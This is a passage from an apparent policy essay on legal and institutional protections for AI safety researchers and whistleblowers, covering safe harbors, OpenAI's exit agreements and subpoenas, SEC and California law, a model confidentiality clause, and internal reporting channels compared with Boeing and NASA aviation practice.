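In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for other companies, launched its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a new template for legal protection (HackerOne, 2026). CyberScoop reported that it builds on the Justice Department's policy and extends to AI safety and unintended behaviour. HackerOne publishes this statement alongside an older one for security research (HackerOne, *Safe Harbor*), so a developer could adopt only the older one and leave safety findings uncovered. Anthropic receives vulnerability reports through HackerOne, but using the platform doesn't commit a company to the AI statement.

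Before step 1, the virologist should therefore find the developer's current safe harbor, save a copy, and check whether it names safety research, who decides what counts as good faith, and whether it covers suspensions. If any of these points is unclear, it is worth asking the developer for written permission and using an account the laboratory can do without.

### Would a safe harbor shelter misuse?

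Developers have a serious objection to these promises. Someone planning to make a weapon would type much the same questions as the virologist, and could also claim to be doing research. If the company hesitates to close that person's account, it might help them make the weapon.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on people's conduct, whatever they call themselves. Someone who collects dangerous answers and never reports a flaw has broken the rules and isn't protected. The developer can also suspend an account before reviewing the case. It would suspend the virologist's account at question 120, examine the appeal, and restore access after seeing the test plan and the report.

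A promise not to sue researchers gives up very little, because fear of a civil suit over terms of service is unlikely to stop someone who is willing to commit mass murder. Developers can also keep strict filters and review appeals later, though this delays honest researchers. The policy needs a deadline for deciding appeals, because a developer that took three months over each one could stop a project without ever refusing an appeal.

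Later review is a weaker safeguard when researchers want an exemption from the filters themselves, because it can't take back instructions that a model has already given. Longpre and colleagues' other proposal suits that kind of access better. Universities or nonprofits would vet researchers in advance, give them traceable access keys, and answer for any misuse. Longpre and colleagues warn that a developer could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics. It makes sense to vet people who need weaker safeguards and to offer everyone else a prompt appeal.

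### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

A developer can put legal pressure on critics without suing them. Field (2025) reported in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI — then the subpoenas came* that a man came to Tyler Johnston's home on 19 August 2025 with a subpoena from OpenAI. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence that a party to a lawsuit can send to people outside it, and OpenAI sent this one as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. Johnston is the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies and had published a 50-page report on OpenAI's history.

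At least seven nonprofits said they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*. OpenAI wanted information about donors and all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* adds that OpenAI asked The Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers. Members of another group, Encode, said OpenAI had also demanded private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

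Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, said the company was preserving evidence and looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He pointed out that Encode had sided with Musk in the case, and he denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. The groups saw the demands as intimidation. The Midas Project, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation denied receiving money from Musk, and Johnston said OpenAI could simply have asked.

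OpenAI's explanation is plausible for some of the questions. If an opponent in a lawsuit were secretly paying for a campaign against the company, the payments could be relevant evidence. But while Encode had filed a brief in the case, the other six groups had no part in the case. OpenAI also could have asked whether Musk funded a group without demanding the group's messages about a state bill. The breadth of the demands is better evidence of intimidation than the fact that OpenAI sent them.

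The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which became law in September 2025, but they may have done lasting damage. According to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*, Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project because of news reports about the subpoena. Insurers might still refuse even if a court later ruled that the demands were too broad.

These groups were campaigners and watchdogs, not red-teamers, but a developer could send the same demands to an independent evaluator whose findings became relevant to a lawsuit.

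Laws against "SLAPPs", lawsuits meant to silence people who speak on public issues, would help only partly. California's law lets defendants ask a judge to strike a claim that arises from such speech. The plaintiff then has to show early on that the claim could succeed. If it can't, the claim ends and the plaintiff normally pays the defendant's legal fees. This would help the virologist if the developer sued for defamation over the published result.

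California's law would be less useful against the other claims in the virologist's case. Federal courts don't apply it to claims under federal statutes, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A claim for breach of terms may survive if the researcher did break them, even if the developer sued to silence criticism. And a subpoena isn't a claim, so there is generally nothing to strike out.

People who receive a subpoena have to use other defences. In a federal case, they can usually suspend a demand for documents by objecting in writing within 14 days, or by the production deadline if that is earlier. The company then has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. Recipients can also ask the judge to cancel or narrow a demand that is too burdensome or would expose confidential donors and supporters. All of this requires a lawyer, which is hard for an organisation with one employee to arrange.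 Anyone funding independent tests should arrange legal help and insurance before the first report comes out, because insurers may refuse cover once a dispute is in the news.

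## Employment contracts: confidentiality, criticism and equity

Independent researchers can criticise a developer fairly freely because they have agreed only to its customer terms. A developer's own staff see far more, and their contracts can restrict what they say in three ways.

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) restricts sharing confidential information. Staff usually sign one when they join, and it continues to apply after they leave. A non-disparagement clause restricts criticism, even if it is based entirely on public facts. A threat to vested equity (shares or similar rights an employee has already earned by staying long enough) restricts speech indirectly, by making the other terms expensive to refuse or break.

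Suppose a biologist on a developer's own testing team resigns over a launch and wants to write, "I no longer trust how this company decides that its models are safe." An NDA alone probably wouldn't prevent this, because the statement reveals no test result, but a non-disparagement clause would. The biologist could refuse to sign one on leaving, but few people will refuse if they would lose $1 million in shares. If the agreement itself is secret, outsiders will assume that the biologist had no complaint.

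### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI combined all of these terms until May 2024. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post that collected the wording and tried to work out who had signed, lists the main ones. Departing employees promised:

- not to make disparaging statements "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation";
- to keep the terms of the agreement secret "now and forever";
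- to accept liability for "all damages OpenAI might incur" if they broke it.

The ban on criticism had no end date. Under OpenAI's equity documents, former staff had 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested equity, but the papers OpenAI sent to at least two people expired after seven days. One of them asked for another week to get legal advice, and OpenAI insisted on the deadline. When another employee asked for two more weeks, OpenAI warned them that not signing could affect their equity.

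One former employee hired a lawyer and declined to sign. OpenAI then said that people who didn't sign couldn't take part in future tender offers, the occasional events at which a private company's staff can sell their shares. The employee kept the shares but had no way to sell them, perhaps for many years.

The equity documents also allowed OpenAI, at its sole discretion, to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. This was more dangerous for internal evaluators than the exit agreement, because an evaluator who reported unwelcome findings could lose both their job and years of earned equity.

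Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left in 2024 and refused to sign. TIME puts the equity he stood to lose at about $2 million. He said it was hard to value but probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He wanted to remain free to criticise the company, though he was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted on joining.

The news site Vox revealed the terms on 17 May 2024, in a story that Willison (2024) quoted the same day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised a day later, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. But according to Gizmodo, documents that Vox obtained the following week showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. The signatures don't prove that Altman lied, since executives sometimes sign things they haven't read,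 but they do show that the threat was company policy rather than something HR staff had added on their own.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now", NBC Los Angeles reported. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism, except those whose agreements also barred the company from criticising them.

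One former employee received an email that lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the ban secret, and had to ask permission to mention it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed such agreements, but found only five who had publicly reported being released. Its list of former staff included people who later worked at Apollo Research and the American and British government institutes, though several others on the original list replied that they had never signed. Organisations that hire evaluators from developers should ask about these agreements and disclose any that remain in force.

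It is less clear how much criticism the agreements prevented. Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and later founded METR, had signed one. She commented on the post that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought the NDA mattered more, since it already prohibited any criticism based on what someone had seen inside the company. She also mentioned developers' informal power, for example to make life harder for a critic's colleagues. Barnes is one person, and people the agreements did frighten were less likely to comment. But if she is right, a developer can drop its non-disparagement clause and still keep most of its control over what former evaluators say.

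### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Two weeks after the reversal, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked developers to go further. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, set out four principles for developers:

1. They would not ban criticism over risks, or retaliate for it by interfering with vested equity or other benefits.
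2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with those recipients and with the public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against anyone who published confidential information about risks after other processes had failed.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group's accusations were thin, and that confidentiality agreements might explain why. The fourth principle, unlike the first, would have helped with those agreements, but it doesn't specify who decides that the other processes have failed.

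In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that staff needed the company's consent to give confidential information to federal authorities and had to give up any reward for reporting violations. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from a law firm that represents whistleblowers, alleged that the contracts were illegal. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights and that it had already changed its exit terms. Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, asked the company for copies of the new wording.

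### Anthropic's correction

Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms too, in its standard severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. It began removing them in June 2024. It said that it had never tied them to vested equity and that anyone who had signed such terms was free to say so.

An employee who turns down a severance agreement usually loses weeks or months of extra pay, whereas OpenAI's staff risked losing pay they had already earned. Defenders of the severance terms added that such terms are common in start-ups, because a company can't easily answer a bitter former employee in public without creating legal risks. Those risks are a good reason to avoid a public quarrel about someone's dismissal, but they don't justify banning criticism of a safety test.

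Anthropic's first statement suggested that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Critics, citing former employees, replied that the secrecy terms had been explicit. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, then clarified that the company wasn't denying having offered secret non-disparagement agreements. Anyone who had signed one could now say so, but Anthropic would continue to honour existing obligations, such as those in mutual agreements.

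### Developers' terms in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic later promised in its safety framework (the version effective May 2025) not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former staff from publicly raising safety concerns. If it offered a non-disparagement clause for other purposes, the employee could disclose that the clause existed.

Google still had contracts of the older kind in November 2026. International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026), summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that some DeepMind employees in London are barred from criticising Google even after they leave. Google says it doesn't enforce this against former employees and has changed the terms for new ones. Existing staff want the wording removed. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins,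 2026) quotes one who told the *Post* that even if the clause isn't enforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

The staff have the better argument. If Google doesn't intend to enforce the clause, it would lose almost nothing by signing a waiver. An executive's assurance may not bind a successor. British law already overrides a contract that blocks a protected disclosure, but employees would have to work out for themselves where that protection ends.

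OpenAI's former staff have criticised it openly since 2024. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a court to hear their argument that the company had abandoned its mission (Fortune, 2025). *‘I’m just stuck’* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Andrew Ho, a researcher who left in July 2026 with about $700,000 in shares that he couldn't yet sell. Within a day of leaving, he was publicly telling former colleagues that AI companies were overvalued. This suggests that OpenAI's reversal on criticism was real, but none of these people was publishing an internal test result. OpenAI still cited confidentiality as its reason for the October 2026 dismissals, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

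Equity can also discourage people from speaking even when their employer makes no threat. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon said that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. Someone with the same worries who was less willing to give up the shares might have stayed quiet for another two months, which is long enough for a developer to launch a model.

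### Which clauses the law already overrides

The SEC's **Rule 21F-17** forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible violation of securities law. Threatening to enforce an NDA against such a report violates the rule, and a contract's wording can violate it even if the company has never enforced the contract. The SEC brought its first case under the rule in 2015, against the engineering company KBR, which had told witnesses in internal investigations not to discuss the investigations without its lawyers' approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of nobody the wording had stopped from reporting.

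Two cases from 2023 are closer to OpenAI's. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million, partly for requiring departing staff to declare, before they could receive deferred pay, that they had filed no complaints with the government. Monolith Resources paid $225,000 over separation agreements in which staff gave up whistleblower awards. Monolith was privately owned, so private ownership does not exempt a developer from the rule. In 2024 J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over agreements with clients, which is a large penalty under this rule but only about 0.02% of OpenAI's reported value of $80 billion that year.

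The rule helps an evaluator only if a finding is connected to securities law. If the developer has told investors that its new model is below the biological-weapons threshold, and the biologist's results show otherwise, the SEC may be interested. The danger alone, without a misleading statement to investors, isn't a securities violation.

Since 2016, American **trade-secret law** has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. Employers are supposed to mention it in confidentiality agreements, and an employer that doesn't can't recover extra damages or legal fees from the worker. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or the public. Because it applies to liability under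 trade-secret law, a developer might still try to sue for breach of contract.

In **California**, an employer can't use a separation agreement to stop people from discussing conduct they reasonably believe is unlawful, and must give them at least five business days to consult a lawyer. That minimum isn't much protection, since OpenAI's seven-day deadline would normally have met it. California courts have also refused to enforce confidentiality terms so broad that they effectively stopped someone from working in the same field.

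| Law | Does it help with a danger that involves no crime or fraud? |
|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | No, unless the developer may have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors |
| Trade-secret immunity | No; the person must suspect a violation of law |
| California's rule on separation agreements | No; it protects talk about unlawful conduct |
| California's rule on discussing working conditions | Perhaps, if managers cut testing time or staff, but it doesn't permit disclosing trade secrets |
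| California's limits on overbroad confidentiality | Sometimes, because a court may refuse to enforce the whole term |
| SB 53, California's 2025 AI safety law | Yes, for certain staff who report some catastrophic dangers to particular recipients |

Most of these laws are written for reports of wrongdoing. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, make the same criticism of ordinary whistleblower laws, which didn't help the "Right to Warn" signatories because the risks they feared weren't illegal. A model may also cross a dangerous threshold without anyone breaking the law, so what the evaluator's contract permits matters a great deal.

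### A narrower confidentiality clause

A broad confidentiality clause makes employees keep "all non-public information" secret indefinitely. That includes both a model's weights, the files a thief could use to run it, and the fact that managers cancelled a safety test. The clause below separates these two kinds of information, starting from the third and fourth "Right to Warn" principles. As with the publication clause for outside evaluators, a lawyer would need to adapt it and fill in the brackets.

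> 1. The Employee must keep the following secret: model weights; security measures and credentials; unpublished code and training methods; personal and customer data; and details that would materially help someone cause severe harm.
> 2. The Employee may report a reasonable concern about severe harm, in confidence, to the Company's board, [public authority], [independent organisation] or a lawyer. The report may include information listed in paragraph 1 that the recipient needs to assess the concern, but never model weights or working credentials.
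> 3. The Employee may publish other non-public facts about such a concern, including that a model reached a capability threshold or that the Company cancelled or overrode a safety test. The Employee must first report them under paragraph 2 and wait twenty working days, or five if the Company plans to release the model sooner.
> 4. No agreement between the parties forbids criticism of the Company's safety practices, or requires either party to hide that the agreement exists.
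> 5. The Company may not cancel or reduce vested equity, or restrict its sale, because the Employee refuses to sign a document, criticises the Company or makes a disclosure that this clause permits.
> 6. If the Company dismisses the Employee within twelve months of a report, equity due to vest in the following six months vests at once, unless [independent reviewer] finds serious misconduct unrelated to the report.
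> 7. If the Employee discloses something in the reasonable but mistaken belief that this clause permits it, the Company may seek a court order against further disclosure, but not damages.
> 8. This clause overrides any conflicting term, and the Company extends it in writing to current and former staff.

Paragraph 7 replaces the unlimited liability in OpenAI's old agreement. Without paragraph 7, an employee who was 90% sure that a disclosure was allowed could still face ruin if they were wrong. Paragraph 8 prevents the situation at DeepMind, where new staff have better terms than existing staff.

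Developers have a strong case for strict secrecy. They can't take back stolen weights, and a training method worth billions may fit into one paragraph. Employees who see only part of a project may not know that a later test overturned an alarming result, or that two harmless details become useful to an attacker when combined. A ban on disclosing anything is also easy to understand and enforce, while a list of exceptions lets a careless or malicious leaker argue that one of them applies.

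The table applies both clauses to the biologist's case.

| What the biologist discloses | Broad clause | Narrower clause |
|---|---|---|
| The weights, to anyone | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The hazardous laboratory step, in public | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The full test record, to a public authority | Forbidden unless a law overrides the contract | Allowed in confidence |
| That the model crossed the threshold, in public | Forbidden | Allowed after the waiting period |
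| "I no longer trust how this company decides that its models are safe" | Allowed if it reveals nothing confidential and no other term bans criticism | Allowed at once |

The objection about theft mostly fails, because the narrower clause keeps the most valuable and dangerous material secret and a spy would ignore either clause. The waiting period deals with some honest mistakes, because during it the company can present the later test that overturned the first. If the biologist then published the old result as though it still stood, the concern would no longer be reasonable and the clause wouldn't protect the disclosure.

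Some of the developer's objections still hold. Announcing that an unreleased model has crossed a biological threshold tells thieves that its weights are worth stealing, and five working days may not be enough to improve security. People who receive disclosures in confidence can leak them. Staff may also write less frankly if a colleague can send their messages to an authority, which would make the company's own safety work worse. A developer could reasonably ask for a longer wait if the independent organisation agreed that publication would expose a specific weakness, but the developer shouldn't be able to grant itself the extension.

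An employee who expects dismissal could also abuse paragraph 6 by filing a report to save some shares. Requiring a reasonable concern and capping the benefit at six months of equity help limit this abuse. Developers may still refuse the paragraph, and I would expect an employee to concede it before conceding the protection for vested equity.

Few employees can negotiate all of this alone. A departing evaluator can still take the full time allowed to consult a lawyer, keep copies of every agreement, and ask for any waiver in writing. Selling vested shares when permitted also reduces the company's leverage over the evaluator. Barnes sold all her OpenAI equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict with METR's work, but she had to wait for one of the company's occasional sales, and OpenAI hadn't let her donate the shares instead.

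## Building internal channels that can carry bad news

The narrower confidentiality clause would let an employee take a concern to the board, but employees at a well-run developer should rarely need to use it. Directors should routinely receive serious test results, so that no single person has to decide to send them.

Suppose the biologist has not resigned and has just found that an unreleased model crosses the developer's biological-weapons threshold. The details differ between companies, but a result like this usually goes through several people before it reaches the board.

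| Handover | How someone who wants the launch can stop or soften the finding |
|---|---|
| Tester to team lead | Ask for another run, which will finish after the launch |
| Team lead to the authors of the risk assessment | Average the result with milder ones, or call it "inconclusive" |
| Authors to the safety committee | Leave it off the agenda, or give seats to people responsible for the launch |
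| Safety committee to chief executive | Pass on the recommendation without the minority view |
| Chief executive to board | Send a short summary after the release |

Most of these steps can also be good practice, since a second run may reveal a mistake and directors can't read every test log. But if each of the five handovers has a 90% chance of passing the finding on intact, it reaches the board intact only 59% of the time. Adding a direct route to the board that works half the time would raise that to about 80%, as long as the two routes don't fail for the same reason.

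At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make the release decision. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse their decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. They then send the assessment, with internal feedback on it, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, so directors normally see the staff's objections after the decision. Anthropic needs approval from both bodies only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on comparisons with competitors' models.

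### Boeing's in-house certifiers

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises more than a thousand Boeing employees to approve designs and inspect aircraft on its behalf. Like an AI developer's internal evaluators, they judge their own employer's product. Their advantage over AI evaluators is that the FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft.

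After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, a U.S. House committee investigated. Its 2020 report cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the certifiers who responded perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also found several cases in which certifiers knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA.

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It made several changes that affect certifiers at companies that build large airliners:

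- The FAA must approve each person whom the company chooses as a certifier.
- The company can't forbid certifiers to talk to the FAA.
- A supervisor who interferes with a certifier's work breaks the law and can face a personal fine.
- Certifiers must report interference to a designated company office, which has to investigate and pass cases on to the FAA.

The Act defines two kinds of interference. The first is blatant or egregious behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the certifier improperly. This definition would miss most of the mild pressure that policy evaluators described in surveys, such as repeated requests to reword a sentence. The second is giving certifiers other duties that conflict with their FAA work. This definition is more useful because nobody has to prove bad intent. An AI developer could copy it by forbidding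 managers to make the same person responsible for both testing a model and getting it released on time.

The FAA's own survey came in 2021, a few months after the Act. About 35% of a small sample of Boeing's certifiers reported problems such as pressure or difficulty being open with the regulator. This doesn't show that pressure had fallen from the earlier survey's 39%, because the two surveys asked different questions, and people may answer a regulator differently from an employer.

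In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act provided better evidence. The panel interviewed more than 250 people and concluded that Boeing's reorganisation of its certifiers had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. But it found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through "salary and furlough ranking", the order in which the company would lay people off. Employees also doubted that Boeing's reporting systems protected those who used them.

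In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of about $3.1 million for safety violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that an employee outside the certification unit had pressured a certifier to sign off a 737 MAX that the certifier had decided didn't comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Opportunities for such pressure seem to have shrunk but not disappeared three years after Congress outlawed it, though the certifier had a regulator willing to act on the case.

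### Pay, vetoes and dissent

The Boeing panel found that the remaining weakness was in pay and promotion, and the lesson applies directly to AI. The person who decides an evaluator's bonus, rating and place in a round of layoffs shouldn't be responsible for the launch. The drawback is that the managers who best understand an evaluator's technical work may be the ones building the model. They can comment in writing on the quality of the work while someone outside the launch team makes the decision. Separate management can't remove every incentive, because a successful launch may raise the value of everyone's shares.

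Overruling a result is different from deciding to release a model despite it. A chief executive may have good reasons to accept a risk, but nobody responsible for the release should be able to change the result or remove it from the record. Anthropic's framework lets the same two people judge both the assessment and the deployment, which makes it easier to dismiss an unwelcome result by calling the evidence weak. It would be safer for the head of evaluations to sign the result and the chief executive to sign a separate decision explaining why the company is releasing the model anyway.

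**Recorded dissent** is useful if the board reads it in the evaluator's own words, since a manager's summary can turn "this model crosses the threshold" into "some staff raised questions". A few sentences are enough to set out the disagreement and the evidence that would settle it. An opponent could obtain these notes in a lawsuit, and they would be embarrassing if the evaluator turned out to be right. Company lawyers may object to the notes for this reason, but it is also why executives would take them seriously.

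Anonymity is hard to provide in a small team. If two people ran the biology test, a report that describes the result points to both of them, even if the software hides the sender. Leaving out details protects the sender but gives the investigator less information. A rule that sends every threshold result to a board committee within, say, two working days solves much of the problem, because the report then doesn't reveal who wanted the board to see it. Anonymous reports are still necessary when someone breaks that rule, and the investigator can protect the sender by asking the whole team the same questions.

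**A complaint against an executive** should go to a non-executive director, and the board should hire an outside investigator. Otherwise the company's lawyers may have to investigate the person who directs their work. In its framework, Anthropic promises that at least one board member will receive any report about the conduct of its Responsible Scaling Officer, but it makes no similar promise there for the chief executive, who shares the final decision with that officer.

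### What five developers publish

**OpenAI** has published the most about its internal reporting channels. It introduced an anonymous reporting line in April 2024, when departing staff were still signing secret agreements not to criticise the company. Its current *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers employees, contractors and anyone else providing services to the company. Staff can go to outside authorities without telling OpenAI first. The policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the definition. That exclusion is reasonable in principle, but a manager could easily punish an evaluator by giving them a bad performance review.

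OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigate, and give an update within 30 days. For some complaints, including retaliation, it may check on the person 30 to 45 days after the case closes. For safety concerns, the Compliance team consults experts and may refer the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee. It may also conclude that the right people have already made the decision. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for finishing it.

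The biologist's wording could therefore affect whether the report is investigated. "The model is more dangerous than we thought" is a safety concern, while "My manager deliberately broke company policy by dropping the test" is an allegation of misconduct, which qualifies for an investigation. If both are true, the biologist should report them separately.

**Anthropic** has a narrower public policy. It covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, while unpublished policies cover other misconduct, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people who raise concerns at AI companies. AIWI thinks outside evaluation organisations may also be able to use the channel. Staff can raise concerns anonymously and choose between recipients, at least one of whom doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports,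 and prompt notice of any that Anthropic substantiates and considers a material safety risk. Anthropic posted the latest version in March 2026, a month after issuing it to staff.

According to AIWI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta had not published whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Google, however, counted its public code of conduct as a policy in the Future of Life Institute's survey of developers, *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), and said that several internal policies also applied. Google and Anthropic both said their policies covered misleading statements to evaluators and safety concerns that involved no rule violation. xAI said its private policy covered only violations of laws and regulations, so it might not cover a finding that a model could help make a weapon. xAI listed managers, lawyers, human resources and outside authorities as recipients of reports, but no board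 member. Meta publishes a general code of conduct that tells staff how to report violations and forbids retaliation.

All four companies that answered these questions said their investigators could look into senior management and hire outside experts without approval. None said its policy set out concrete remedies for retaliation, such as compensation or a transfer. An evaluator who relies on the policy alone therefore knows that the company may punish whoever retaliated, but has no promise that it will repair the harm.

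The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored Google 4.9 out of 10, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0. The top three companies had similar scores but different weaknesses. OpenAI got full marks for making its policy accessible, where Anthropic got 0, but only 3 for the range of people it protected, where Anthropic got 10. Both companies have since published new policies, so their scores are out of date.

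### The campaign to publish the policies

AIWI started its campaign in July 2025, when only OpenAI had published its policy. According to The Information, an unnamed AI company responded with a cease-and-desist letter. It is hard to see what the company needed to protect, since a policy about reporting concerns shouldn't contain trade secrets.

Publishing a policy for raising concerns lets outsiders find its gaps. AIWI reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with a group of experts and gave the company 13 recommendations. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI judged that the revised version at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations, so AIWI can't be credited with all of the changes. AIWI still found no way to appeal an outcome and little detail on the Compliance team's independence. The policy's promises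 against retaliation may also not be enforceable beyond what the law already requires.

The campaign's other main finding was that staff often don't know their company's system or don't trust it. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of the current and former insiders interviewed didn't know about the channels or didn't understand them. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had taken training on internal whistleblowing. AIWI doesn't report how many people said these things, and people with complaints may have been more willing to talk to it, so these accounts are evidence that the problem exists but not of how common it is.

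### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 requires the largest frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents can use it to report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law's transparency rules. These staff probably include most internal dangerous-capability evaluators. Each month, the developer must update the person who made the report. As Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains, it must also send quarterly summaries to its officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. Staff must receive written notice of their rights each year.

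The monthly updates help because a developer can't silently drop a report. The quarterly summaries are too slow for a launch dispute. If the biologist reports a danger twelve days before release, the board may not receive the summary until weeks after the model is out. The law sets only a minimum, so a developer can promise its directors immediate notice of any report about an imminent launch.

Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee may use the channel in "good faith", but the protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger or violation exists. A junior tester with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel correctly and have no claim under this law if someone identified and punished them. The channel isn't designed for contracted evaluators, and the law doesn't protect them from retaliation.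 OpenAI appears to let all its personnel use its anonymous line for these concerns, but AIWI noted that the company's policy didn't explicitly promise the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors.

The EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. METR (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of the Code's safety and security chapter, which the European AI Office was due to begin enforcing in August 2026. Meta declined to sign.

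Signatories promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives examples of what would indicate one:

- Staff who assess risks have enough independence and suitable incentives.
- Staff can challenge decisions.
- Anonymous surveys find that staff know the channels and feel comfortable raising concerns.
- Staff use the channels, and the company acts on their reports.
- The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year.
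- It doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about serious risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

These are examples of good practice, so a signatory could argue that it has a healthy culture without meeting all of them. But unlike SB 53, the Code addresses whether people use a channel as well as whether one exists.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

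In October 1974 a United Airlines crew narrowly missed a mountain near Washington, D.C., after misunderstanding an approach instruction. United warned its own pilots, but other airlines didn't hear about it. Six weeks later a TWA flight hit the same mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the reports.

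The Aviation Safety Reporting System still works this way. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report to NASA, which removes the identifying details before adding it to a database. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it may still record the violation. But it will waive the fine or suspension if the person meets all of these conditions:

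1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
3. The FAA had not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The system has received well over a million reports. It gives people a personal reason to report quickly, and it puts an organisation they trust between them and the one they fear.

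The immunity has limits that matter for AI. It restrains only the FAA, so an airline can still discipline or dismiss the pilot. It also mainly protects people who report their own mistakes, whereas an evaluator with an unwelcome finding is usually reporting a problem with someone else's product or decision.

A developer could use NASA's method for collecting aviation safety reports to learn about mistakes in its own evaluations. An engineer who discovers that they tested the wrong version of a model, or left a safeguard on during a capability test, has a strong incentive to keep quiet until after the launch. The developer could promise not to discipline anyone who reports an unintentional mistake of this kind within ten days. An outside body could receive reports from several developers and publish the lessons without names. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands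 of pilots fly the same aircraft, because a detailed account of an AI test might identify the company and even the team. The method would therefore work better for common errors than for a unique finding about an unreleased model.

### Empty channels and the figures worth publishing

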